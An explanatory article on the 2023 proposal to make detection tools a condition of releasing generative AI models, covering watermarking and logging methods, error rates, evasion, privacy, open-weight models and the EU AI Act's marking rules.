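# Responses to the 2023 proposal that generative AI models must come with detection tools, and the laws that resemble it

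## What the 2023 proposal asks for and who supported it

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound and video that people often cannot tell from human work. A detection mandate legally requires the maker of such a model to supply a working tool that recognises the model's output. In 2023 a group of researchers led by Alistair Knott, of Victoria University of Wellington, and Dino Pedreschi, of the University of Pisa, proposed a strict mandate under which a company may not release a model to the public unless it can show such a tool. The proposal fits a wider shift in the debate about fake content, which, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks in AI oversight, moved from monitoring patterns of online traffic to examining how the content is produced.

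### The authors and their two texts

Knott and Pedreschi led a project on social media governance at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative of governments and experts that works on AI policy. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) first set out the rule in a July GPAI report, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*. They followed it in October with an article, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

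Twelve people signed the article. The best known are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning. Andrew Trotman, a computer scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, is listed eighth, and the July report lists him as an invited specialist. Neither text attributes a particular part of the argument to any one author.

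Both texts concern foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many products, such as chatbots and image generators. The July report's rule would apply only to developers whose new models advance the state of the art, while the October article covers any foundation model intended for public use. A company releasing a chatbot similar to last year's best would therefore be covered only under the October version. The July report also deals mainly with text. It stirred "considerable discussion" among researchers and policymakers, according to the article, which spends much of its length answering questions they raised. Where the two texts differ, the article gives the authors' current view.

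The July report also cites OpenAI's release of GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI released the language model in stages from February to November 2019, while it and outside partners studied the risks. Much of that work tested whether people or software could recognise the model's text. People did badly, but classifiers did better, with accuracy as low as 74% for versions of GPT-2 tuned to a specific domain and around 95% on texts of about 200 words. Knott and colleagues concede that OpenAI never made a working detector an explicit condition of release. They think the condition was implicit in the decision, and they want a formal process of that kind back.

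### What the rule requires

Under the 2023 proposal, an organisation that develops a foundation model for public use must demonstrate, before release, a tool that reliably detects the content the model generates. After release, anyone must be able to use the tool for free to check whether the model produced all or part of any item, wherever the item came from.

Knott and colleagues exempt spell checkers and simple image editors, because these do not create content from scratch. They also exempt a model whose output never leaves the client company that ordered it. Firms that build products on someone else's model are exempt too, since the detector for the underlying model will still recognise the output. This exemption keeps the number of regulated organisations small. The article leaves open whether the rule would apply to models already on the market or to code on public repositories. It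 also names no authority to judge the demonstration on which the rule depends, which is a large gap.

### Why the duty falls on the maker

Knott and colleagues start from the claim that readers need to ask different questions of a text if a machine wrote it, though they do not argue that machine writing is worse. A teacher, for example, wants to know how much a student has learned, and an employer how carefully a contractor oversaw a report. A social media moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a mass campaign, and a patient how thoroughly the doctor checked the advice for errors.

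The July report went further and claimed a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced a text. The article still holds that position but relies more on a narrower one modelled on food labelling, where shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but their need to know about particular products justifies the cost to the producer. The narrower claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to accept a new right, but it has to be argued separately for each setting.

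Requiring whoever posts AI content to label it would cost AI companies less than providing detection tools. The 2023 proposal supports labelling duties but argues that readers cannot rely on strangers to obey them. It also argues that outside software cannot be trusted to fill the gap for long. Forensic detection, which recognises AI output from its own features without any mark or log, depends on differences between human and machine work, and those differences shrink as generators improve. Reliable detection then requires companies to build support for it into their generators.

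Knott adds another reason in *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, a set of slides from about March 2024. Only the provider (the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market) sees the prompts, so only the provider can tell whether the model wrote an essay from scratch or tidied up a student's own draft.

None of this shows that companies need a law to make them act, and the best evidence for that came later. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Trotman, Russell and Bengio also signed, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had held an internal detector for ChatGPT text for two years while it debated whether to release it. The detector was reportedly "99.9% effective" on long enough passages. One obstacle to release was a survey in which nearly 30% of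 users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported reliable detection and a rival did not. If the account is right, a company that acts alone risks losing customers, and a rule that also binds its rivals removes much of that risk.

### How a detector could recognise AI output

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator adds to its content and that a matching detector can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio, describes the usual forms: subtle patterns across the pixels of an image, patterns in the sound wave of an audio clip, and slight biases in the word choice of a text.

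The text scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the 2023 article cites, makes a model's text detectable by biasing its word choice. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, for example in equal halves, and the model is made more likely to pick a favoured one. A human writer who doesn't know the rule uses favoured words about half the time. In 200 words that means about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the detector counts 140, the excess is more than five standard deviations, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The same 70% share in a 20-word passage gives 14 favoured words against an expected 10, an excess of less than two standard deviations, which a human could easily produce. Short texts are therefore hard for any detector of this type.

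With logging, the provider keeps a private record of everything its model generates, and the detector searches that record for a match, much as a plagiarism checker searches published work. Knott and colleagues think this method deserves more attention than it gets. It appears to withstand paraphrasing better than watermarks do, and the leading AI companies already have great expertise in search.

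The article also lists statistical methods that need no mark or log, such as DetectGPT, by Mitchell and colleagues. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the model then assigns it a lower probability, as tends to happen with text the model wrote. Including such methods is a little odd, since the article predicts that forensic detection will become less effective.

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of where the content came from. It can mark content as human-made as well as machine-made. A camera, for instance, can record when and where it took a photograph. The 2023 article mentions provenance systems of this broad kind only as something detection may need as evasion improves. In the 2024 follow-up, Knott and colleagues treat them as a supplement to detectors, partly because the record is often lost when someone copies the content.

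The proposed law would require "a reliable detection mechanism" without naming any of these techniques. Providers would choose how to build one, so that the law does not become outdated as the technology changes. The paper criticizes the watermarking pledges that several AI companies made in 2023 as too weak, because they specify a mechanism instead of a result and do not cover AI-generated text. The drawback of the proposed wording is that the law's effect would depend almost entirely on how "reliable" is defined.

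### What a user would see

A provider's detector can identify only content from that provider's model, but a teacher with a suspicious essay does not know which chatbot the student used, if any. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the Washington think tank Brookings, raises the same problem with watermarks: each developer can build detectors only for its own mark, so somebody has to coordinate. Knott and colleagues propose a combined tool that sends an item to the detectors of all the generators in common use and collects the results. A company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the AI companies themselves could run it. The tool would miss content from obscure models, but Knott and colleagues accept this because they expect a few systems to hold most of the market.

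Suppose the teacher uploads a 1,500-word essay. The combined tool sends it to each provider's detector; one provider looks for its watermark, another searches its log. The tool then returns a report, similar to one from the plagiarism checker Turnitin, that marks the passages that are probably AI-generated and gives a confidence interval for each. For a short answer the teacher would get a single probability, and for a sentence or two perhaps nothing. The tool should treat the essay as human work if the student wrote it and took a few scattered suggestions from a chatbot, but as AI-generated if the suggestions are dense. The article gives no numerical threshold between the two.

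If the tool marks three paragraphs of a student's essay, that does not prove the student cheated. In the follow-up, Knott and colleagues suggest that the teacher talk to the student and check that they understand the content. They put most weight on avoiding false positives, where human-made content is wrongly reported as AI-generated, because these damage people's reputations. An unmarked essay may still contain AI-generated text, since the student may have used a model outside the combined tool or a paraphraser that defeated the detector.

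### Reliability and cost

Knott and colleagues expect people to attack any detector, and they ask for one that is reliable "in the current adversarial context". The required robustness, meaning how well detection survives ordinary or deliberate changes to the content, therefore changes as attacks do. A provider whose watermark could already be defeated by common paraphrasing software would not pass, even if its detector worked on unaltered text. The detector would not have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. The article does not specify whether a provider must repeat the demonstration when a new attack appears after release.

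The proposal also deliberately omits acceptable error rates, leaving officials to set them when they interpret the law and revise them as technology changes. The only principle it sets for the test is that the detector must be tried on human and AI content that was not in its training data. Most technical doubts concern whether a detector can pass such a test, especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

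Under the 2023 proposal, the provider pays for the detector and users get it free. The company could earn some of the money back from advertising, and smaller firms could build on open-source detectors. Governments might fund research into shared tools. The proposal weighs these costs against the burden of having no detector, such as the hours teachers spend checking work by other means. It adds that AI companies want detection for their own purposes, because a model repeatedly trained on its own output can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse.

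Current practice falls well short of free public access to detection tools. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, since revised) reports that the text watermark OpenAI deployed in 2026 runs only in the EU or where users opt in, and that outsiders must apply to use its detector. Google has published its text watermarking and detection tools, but to check a deployed model's output, a user needs the settings used to generate it, which Google gives only to people who apply.

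### Who endorsed it

Russell and Bengio support the mandate itself in the 2023 article and again in the 2024 follow-up, which restates the rule. Their names give the proposal weight, but because they co-wrote it, their support doesn't show how others received it. Knott and colleagues' claim that the proposal had "good traction" with policymakers in the EU and the US doesn't show this either, and only the legislative record can test that claim.

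Neither GPAI nor the OECD adopted the proposal. The July report carries a notice that it reflects the personal opinions of the experts involved and not necessarily GPAI's views, and the GPAI working group agreed only to publish it. The OECD (2025) lists the report on its AI policy site with a similar disclaimer.

Support for better marking in general is much easier to find. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, asked for "provenance and watermarking systems". Knott and colleagues, whose proposal came later, present their rule as one possible part of what the letter demanded. The Mozilla Foundation stresses clear disclosure of synthetic content. Brookings considers it realistic to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content from popular models, but expects watermarks to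 be of limited use where the stakes are high. A person could hold any of these positions on disclosure and watermarking while opposing a bar on releasing models without detection tools.

The release condition has little independent support. Nemecek and colleagues, computer scientists at Case Western Reserve University, come closest to endorsing it. They list "detection as a condition of release", along with third-party audits, among existing remedies for companies' weak incentives, and say their own contribution is to combine such remedies into one enforceable chain of standards, audits and penalties. They share the 2023 article's demand for detection that outsiders can test, and would add independent testing, which the article does not specify. But they give the release condition only half a sentence, and their framework concerns watermarking.

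The November 2025 update to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists the article among its references. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it for the statement that researchers are developing detectors for AI-generated content, including content with no watermark or metadata, and warns that such techniques have limited success. It cites the article only as a source on detection technique and does not mention a legal duty there. The article itself predicts that detection without a mark will fail as generators improve.

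## Objections on reliability, privacy and open-weight models

Few critics address the 2023 proposal by name. Most of the doubts come from general work on watermarks and detectors, but they matter more for this proposal than for a labelling law, because it would keep a model off the market until its detector works. They concern how often detectors err, what a check reveals about the writer, and how far the rule would still work once anyone can download a model and alter it.

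### Error rates and length

The watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which makes a model favour words on a secret list, allows an exact calculation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, γ the share of the vocabulary on the list, and g the number of listed tokens the detector counts. A writer who doesn't know the list will hit it about γT times. The detector computes

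z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. The original scheme reports a watermark when z passes 4.

Suppose the list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25) and a 200-token passage contains 75 listed tokens. The number expected by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 4.1 and the detector reports a mark. Fewer than one human passage in 10,000 would score that high. A 40-token passage with the same share of listed tokens has 15, compared with 10 expected by chance. Its z is only 1.8, and roughly one human passage in twenty would score at least that high. At a fixed share, z grows with the square root of the length, so the passage would need about 190 tokens to reach the threshold of 4. A provider can lower the threshold to catch shorter texts, but the detector will then wrongly flag more human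 writing.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of human-written ones. If a school checked 1,000 passages of that length, 100 of them written by ChatGPT with the watermark, the detector would catch about 80 of those and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. About one in ten flagged passages would therefore be a student's own work.

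The combined tool in the 2023 proposal increases the risk of false positives, because each added detector can wrongly flag human work. If 100 independent detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of human items, the chance that at least one of them flags a given item is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At a 1% error rate, ten detectors produce about the same result. Knott and colleagues expect the tool to cover only the few generators in common use, and five detectors at 0.1% would flag only about 0.5% of human items. Detectors may also misclassify the same formulaic prose, in which case their errors overlap and the total is lower. The article does not specify whether officials should set the acceptable error rate for each detector or for the combined tool, and with many detectors the difference is large.

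### Edited text

Editing the text makes detection much harder. Each replacement word is on the secret list only by chance, so the count moves back towards γT and z falls. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate drops to 17% after a quarter of the words change. If all 100 ChatGPT passages in the school example were edited that much and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector would flag 17 of them and still wrongly flag the work of 9 innocent students.

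Nemecek and colleagues, who cite the 2023 article but test watermarks in general, found that watermarks in images and video survived everyday changes far better than those in text and audio. They made five watermarked items in each medium and applied changes such as summarising, compression or a different playback speed. For text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of the 10 originals but only 1 of the 20 altered versions. For images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 altered versions. The samples are tiny, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

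In a larger experiment, the same group had a second AI model reword text from a first, as happens when people reuse AI writing. A detector for Google's text watermark, set to a 1% false-positive rate, caught 82% of 250 passages from the first model, but only 5% to 7% after the rewording. When the second model added its own watermark, that model's detector found it in about 40% of cases. A mandate that covers most generators but not all would therefore fail to detect more than the uncovered models' own output, because a single unmarked model can erase the watermarks of all the others.

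Nemecek and colleagues accept a mathematical result that an adversary with unlimited resources can remove any watermark. Tests by several groups have found that determined users with modest resources often succeed too. The standard proposed by Nemecek and colleagues would test watermarks only against routine editing and limited attacks. In high-stakes settings such as elections and education, it would require detecting at least 90% of watermarked items after such changes while flagging no more than 1% of human-made ones.

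OpenAI's text watermark would not meet that standard even on unedited passages. If officials adopted the standard as the meaning of "reliable" and OpenAI had no better method, the 2023 rule would keep ChatGPT's models off the market. A much lower standard would allow the models but accept detectors that ordinary editing defeats. The rule's effect would therefore depend on the standard officials chose, which could make it a ban, a formality or something useful in between.

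Scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, were also sceptical. Their 2024 policy brief, *Generative AI Transparency*, compares metadata, watermarks, stored fingerprints and forensic detection on whether each identifies content efficiently, leaves the content intact, survives ordinary alteration and resists deliberate manipulation. It finds that no technique does all four sufficiently for text, audio, images and video, and recommends combining techniques and doing more basic research. The brief cites the July 2023 GPAI report on why identification matters but does not assess the release condition. It presents the views of its four authors, not those of the Commission.

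Knott and colleagues concede much of this. In 2023 they predicted an arms race between detection and evasion with or without a law, and said the rule would not give consumers a perfect detector. In 2024 they compared this contest to Google's long fight against people who manipulate search rankings. Google has never won that fight for good, but search remains usable. They expect combinations of methods to work better than any single one, and they want testers to check that false positives do not fall more heavily on some demographic groups. They also suggest that scientists might keep some detection research out of public venues so that attackers cannot study it.

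The comparison with search is fair if companies only have a duty to keep working on detection, but it fits poorly if they must have a working detector before release. Google can keep operating while spammers are ahead. Under the 2023 proposal, a company with a new text model would have to delay its release until detection caught up. The 2024 paper accepts that evaders may sometimes be ahead and approves of legal wording that requires only what is technically feasible, a weaker requirement than the 2023 proposal's.

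The 2024 paper suggests that during such periods, newspapers and social media companies should tell readers that their usual checks for AI content are not working. This would partly address another worry, that people will trust whatever a detector does not flag. Nemecek and colleagues call this false confidence the strongest argument against relying on watermarks, and cite a psychology experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made readers believe the unlabelled ones more. They blame weak, unaudited watermarks for the problem and want providers to publish how their watermarks fail.

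### OpenAI's withheld detector

OpenAI's record is the best real-world evidence on whether providers can detect their own text and whether they want to. The company released a forensic classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because of low accuracy. That fits the 2023 article's claim that detection without help from the generator will not keep working. OpenAI's unreleased detector suggests that a provider can detect its own model's text far more reliably.

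However, the 99.9% figure for the withheld detector comes from a newspaper's account of an internal tool, and the figures for the 2026 watermark are much lower. Both could be right, since the results depend so much on passage length and threshold. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and the company is opening its detector to researchers first. By contrast, anyone can use a public tool to check images and, since July 2026, supported audio files, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI already provides roughly what Knott and colleagues asked for in those media, which suggests that a mandate limited to images and audio would be much easier to meet technically.

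The evidence on incentives is more consistent. The survey of ChatGPT users suggested that OpenAI would lose business if it alone watermarked its text. The company also worried that people could bypass the mark and that it might deter non-native English speakers, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*. Many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after news broke in 2026 that Anthropic was watermarking the model's text, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Some feared that readers who found a mark would assume the AI had done all the work.

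That fear is reasonable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark does not prove Claude wrote a text, because Claude may only have proofread or translated it. To avoid this problem, Knott and colleagues suggested in a 2024 paper that a provider, which can see the prompts, could omit the mark or the log entry when a person did a sizeable part of the writing. Anthropic's warning implies that readers cannot yet rely on providers to do this.

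Nemecek and colleagues add that a company can earn a good reputation by announcing a watermark without letting outsiders test it, while a robust, testable watermark costs money and may drive users away. Companies acting voluntarily will therefore tend to produce weak watermarks. This supports some kind of mandate, but not necessarily a release condition, because fines or compulsory audits could change the same incentives.

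### Privacy of logs and checks

Logging could make text detection more reliable, but it has the worst privacy problem. A provider that records everything its model writes also records its users' draft contracts and the answers to their medical questions. The 2023 article calls the log private but does not limit how long a provider may keep it or specify who else could demand access.

The case for logging rests largely on an experiment in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Krishna and colleagues stored 15 million passages from one language model, reworded some of the model's output by machine, and searched the store for the closest match in meaning. With the threshold set to match 1% of human passages by mistake, the search found 80% to 97% of the reworded passages, depending on the setting. At the same false-positive rate, rewording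 cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, the statistical method that needs no log, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

These results are much better than those for reworded watermarks, but 15 million passages is a small log for a popular chatbot. A larger log is more likely to contain something close to what a person wrote independently, so the provider must require closer matches to keep false positives at 1%, and will miss more reworded text. The log also includes text the model has quoted, so a student who quotes the same poem as the model will match it. The Joint Research Centre says that storing fingerprints (short identifiers calculated from the content) at scale requires dedicated infrastructure. It also warns that small changes to the content can alter its fingerprint, although this matters less for a search by meaning like that of Krishna and colleagues.

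Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that an outsider could also use a search service to learn whether a particular text is in the log, and therefore whether somebody used the model to produce it. Rate limits and yes-or-no answers reduce this privacy risk but don't eliminate it.

A provider can check for a watermark without storing its users' text, but someone still has to submit the text for checking. A teacher who uses the combined tool sends a student's essay to every participating provider, including companies whose products the student has never used. Nemecek and colleagues warn that records of these queries could be used for surveillance. The researchers would require companies to limit how long they keep the records and what they use them for. They would also restrict basic certification to marks that identify the model, because a separate mark for each user would let the provider trace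 a text to a person.

Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, consider a different danger, that the person checking the text will misuse the detector. Someone who can test any text could scan a stranger's public posts to learn which subjects that person needs AI help with, and use that for phishing or blackmail. An employer authorised to check published reports could also run the same detector on confidential drafts.

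One proposed way to limit misuse of detection keys is to give each AI output an attribute, such as its subject, and issue keys that work only for certain attributes. At a scientific conference, the organiser responsible for one field could test papers in that field, but marked papers from other fields would appear unmarked. The organiser could still misuse the key within that field. The scheme also depends on software that assigns attributes consistently, even after small changes to a text.

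Huang and colleagues discuss watermarks in general, but their remedy conflicts with the 2023 proposal, under which anyone may check any item from anywhere. Open access helps a snoop as much as it helps a reader who comes across a suspicious post. Knott and colleagues have not fully answered this objection. Their 2024 paper discusses privacy mainly for signed metadata. They want a way to prove that a human made an item without revealing who, and mention the German identity card as a possible model. They propose no similar safeguard for logs or uploaded texts.

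If the teacher could download the detector, the essay would stay on the teacher's computer, but attackers could use the detector to remove or forge watermarks. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that publishing half of a watermark's key and keeping the other half secret carries a real but limited risk. If that result holds up, people could check text for free without sending their documents to a central service.

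### Open-weight models

Logging fails for open-weight models because people run them on their own computers, where the provider never sees the output. Watermarking is only slightly more reliable. The Joint Research Centre notes that removing the marking from an open model can be as simple as deleting a line of code, and that publishing the detector's code also helps attackers.

The 2023 article proposes the same rule for providers of open models as for everyone else, while acknowledging that enforcement would be harder. It argues that most open models are modifications of a few core models, citing a 2023 family tree of 15,821 language models from the public repository Hugging Face. If the developers of the core models include marking at release, and their licences require anyone who modifies the models to keep it, much of the open ecosystem should comply. Developers could also obfuscate the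 marking code, scrambling it so that it still runs but is hard to find and remove. According to the article, regulators would notice any generator with many users, and ordinary police work would have to deal with small groups such as state-backed propagandists.

This answer is reasonable for companies that build products on open models, since they have a business to lose. It does little about individuals who run the models at home. Obfuscation helps only when people use the developer's software, and they can usually run the weights with other software. The Joint Research Centre mentions a sturdier approach, in which developers build the mark into the model itself. For example, they can watermark every training image so that the model's output carries the mark whatever software runs it.

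By 2024 Knott and colleagues were calling for regulation to prevent the open release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones from the best-resourced developers. They argued that copies of open models multiply beyond control, that users can strip out the marking, and that people can use the models to practise evading other companies' detectors. This goes well beyond the 2023 proposal, and someone could accept a detection mandate for commercial chatbots but reject a ban on openly releasing frontier models.

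The two-model experiment of Nemecek and colleagues supports part of this argument, since the model that erased the first model's watermark was open-weight. But that model had only about 7 billion parameters, far below the frontier, and a ban on new frontier releases would leave models of that size available. The 2023 article suggested that the rule should depend on how realistic a model's output is, because developers can distil small models from large ones. By that standard, a ban aimed at the frontier would miss many of the models that matter for detection. It also would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

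Supporters of open release also dispute the size of the risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that policymakers should look at marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. They found too little research to assess this risk for most kinds of misuse. They weigh that uncertain harm against the benefits of wider scientific access, more competition and less concentration of power in a few companies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024) also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring. Neither work responds to the detection proposal, and marginal risk is harder to measure for detection because one unmarked model can undo the marks on other models' output.

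Openness also directly helps detection. Nemecek and colleagues could test Google's text watermark only because Google had published both the watermark and a model to run it on. The watermark is now included in a widely used free software library, so developers of open models can add it with little effort.

Developers have not followed the 2024 advice. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. Nemecek and colleagues propose a rule that could work alongside such releases. Every provider would submit its marking system to a shared benchmark, but whoever deploys a model in a sensitive setting would pay for a full audit, rather than the developer who published the weights. The rule would require an audit for a company selling an essay tutor to schools, but it would still not cover a person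 generating fake posts at home.

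## The European Union's marking and detection rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make the output of their generative systems detectable, but it does not make a working detector a condition of release. The closest parallels to the 2023 proposal are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide from June 2026 to complying with the Act. Pedreschi helped draft the code.

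### From Parliament's amendment to Article 50(2)

The European Parliament adopted its amendments to the draft Act in June 2023. In one of them, Recital 60g, it asked for it to be made clear that content from a generative foundation model was produced by an AI system, not a human. Recitals explain a law's purpose without imposing duties, and Recital 60g did not mention detection tools.

Article 50(2) of the final 2024 Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to give the output a machine-readable mark and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A provider that embedded a watermark but kept the key secret and offered nobody a detector could meet the marking duty and still fail the detection duty. However, the article does not specify who must be able to check the content, with what tool or at what price. Recital 133 lists watermarks,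 metadata, logging and other techniques but, like the 2023 proposal, leaves the choice to providers.

The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take into account the costs, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. These allowances are the most important difference from the 2023 proposal, because they let a provider release a model whose text nobody can reliably detect, as long as it offers the best detection available.

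The four required qualities are also hard to measure. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, attributes this to the variety of watermarks and how quickly they change. The Commission's documents also define the terms differently. A European Commission (2026) study from May defines effectiveness as how well a technique distinguishes AI text from human text. The Code, published a month later, calls a solution effective when people can access and understand its results, and treats accuracy as part of reliability.

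Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems that the law authorises to fight crime, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026) summarises. Open-source systems get no exemption, according to *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), which combines a legal analysis with a survey of image generators.

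The Act also places the duty on different companies than the 2023 proposal, which would regulate the developer of the foundation model and exempt firms that build on it. Article 50(2) regulates the provider of the finished system, so a start-up that sells a chatbot built on another company's model has its own duty, although it can rely on the model maker's watermark and detector. A developer that releases only a model may sign the Code voluntarily, which implies that Article 50(2) does not bind it directly. This is a large gap for open-weight models, because many developers publish the weights and leave others to build systems on them.

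Article 50 was due to apply to all systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept that date for new systems but gave providers until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

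### Did the proposal influence the rules?

Knott and colleagues say they discussed their idea with members of Parliament and Commission staff, but concede that the origins of legal wording are hard to trace. Parliament adopted Recital 60g a month before the GPAI report came out, so the published report cannot have prompted it, though earlier conversations might have.

The proposal could have had more influence on the word "detectable", which does not appear in Recital 60g. Negotiators agreed the final text in December 2023, after the July report and the October article had appeared. Recital 133 also mentions logging, which Knott and colleagues thought deserved more attention. But marking AI content was a common idea by then. The Future of Life Institute had called for watermarking in a March 2023 letter, and several AI companies had pledged it that summer, so negotiators could easily have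 arrived at the same wording without the proposal.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the Code, which names Pedreschi as a vice-chair of the working group on marking and detection. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, chaired the group. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, Pedreschi was one of six independent experts who led the drafting and revised the text over three rounds of consultation, in a process with more than 187 participants. Some influence on the Code is therefore likely, although the published text does not show who contributed which measure. Influence on the Act itself remains unproven.

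### Testing and detectors under the Code

The Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. But the Code requires signatories to provide free detectors and run tests before release, and Article 50(2) mentions neither. The Code bases the detector requirement on the word "detectable" in the Article. A company that has not signed could argue that a cheaper solution also satisfies the Act.

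Signatories must test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. This is close to the 2023 release condition, although the 2023 article did not specify whether providers must repeat the test. No authority has to approve the results in advance. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own, subject to later review by the authorities. The Code requires low error rates but does not give a number.

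The robustness test covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes such as paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Current text watermarks do badly on paraphrases, so signatories will have to rely heavily on the Code's qualification "to the extent technically feasible". *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) proposes a way to make compliance easier to audit when the evidence is this weak. Its detector can return "inconclusive", which would be more useful to a teacher than a forced yes or no. It also has separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to the model and wrongly ruling the model out.

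The detector must be free, as in the 2023 proposal, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very many requests if its detector is expensive to run. Even then, it may not charge researchers, schools, journalists, regulators and some other groups.

The general public must normally be able to use the detector for any system whose output they may see. The exception is free-form text, meaning plain text outside a file format such as PDF. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts until better methods become standard. Educational organisations count as experts, so a school could get access while a student it accuses of cheating might not. The 2023 proposal would give the tool to both. However, the restriction keeps an error-prone detector away from people who might treat its result as proof.

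Knott and colleagues also wanted a single tool that queries every common detector. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027 and offers several ways to do it:

- a standard access method that lets a shared tool route queries to different detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
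- another solution that works comparably well

A signpost would avoid two problems with the combined tool proposed in 2023. The teacher would send the essay to only one company instead of all of them, and false positives from many detectors would not accumulate. But a signpost in plain text would need its own pattern, and editing could damage that pattern too.

### Marks, logs and privacy

The Commission's Code requires AI-generated images, audio, video and text inside files to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A screenshot of a picture loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none.

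The threshold for marking text is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva told Euractiv the drafters had discussed it with major providers. Most social media posts and many product reviews are shorter, so a campaign could post thousands of unmarked AI-written comments, even though exposing such campaigns was one of the main purposes of the 2023 proposal.

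The Code is also less neutral about techniques than the proposal. A company that wants to avoid watermarks must prove that its alternative works at least as well. Logging is optional and is not enough on its own, even though it may survive paraphrasing better than watermarks do. Forensic detection is also optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

The Code improves on the 2023 article most in its privacy rules. A company that offers a detector as a service must delete submitted content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. A company that chooses logging may record only outputs, and must give users control over what it stores and for how long. These rules address much of the worry about a teacher sending essays to several AI companies, if someone checks whether the companies comply. They do not stop an authorised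 user from running the detector on someone else's private drafts.

Signatories to the Code must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, for example in their terms of use, but those using open-source licences need only include a warning in the documentation. Knott and colleagues had relied on licences that require people to keep the marking, a term the developer can at least enforce against a business. The Code encourages model makers to build watermarks into their models but does not require it.

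### Claude's text watermark

These rules first drew wide public notice when Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. To choose each word, the model draws several candidates using its normal probabilities. Each candidate gets a score based on a secret key and the preceding words. A knockout tournament then compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances. A detector with the key recalculates the scores for a finished text and averages them.

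Consider a simplified tournament with two candidates, each of which scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it scores 1 three times out of four. If the model is so sure of the next word that it draws the same one twice, the score is 1 only half the time, just as in human writing. Let d be the share of draws that produce two different words. The average score of marked text is then

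1/2 + d/4,

compared with 1/2 for unmarked text. In a 200-token essay with d = 0.5, the detector expects 125 ones instead of 100, an excess of about 3.5 standard deviations. In 200 tokens of computer code with d = 0.1, it expects only 105, an excess of 0.7 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Real versions use more rounds, but they face the same problem when the model has little choice.

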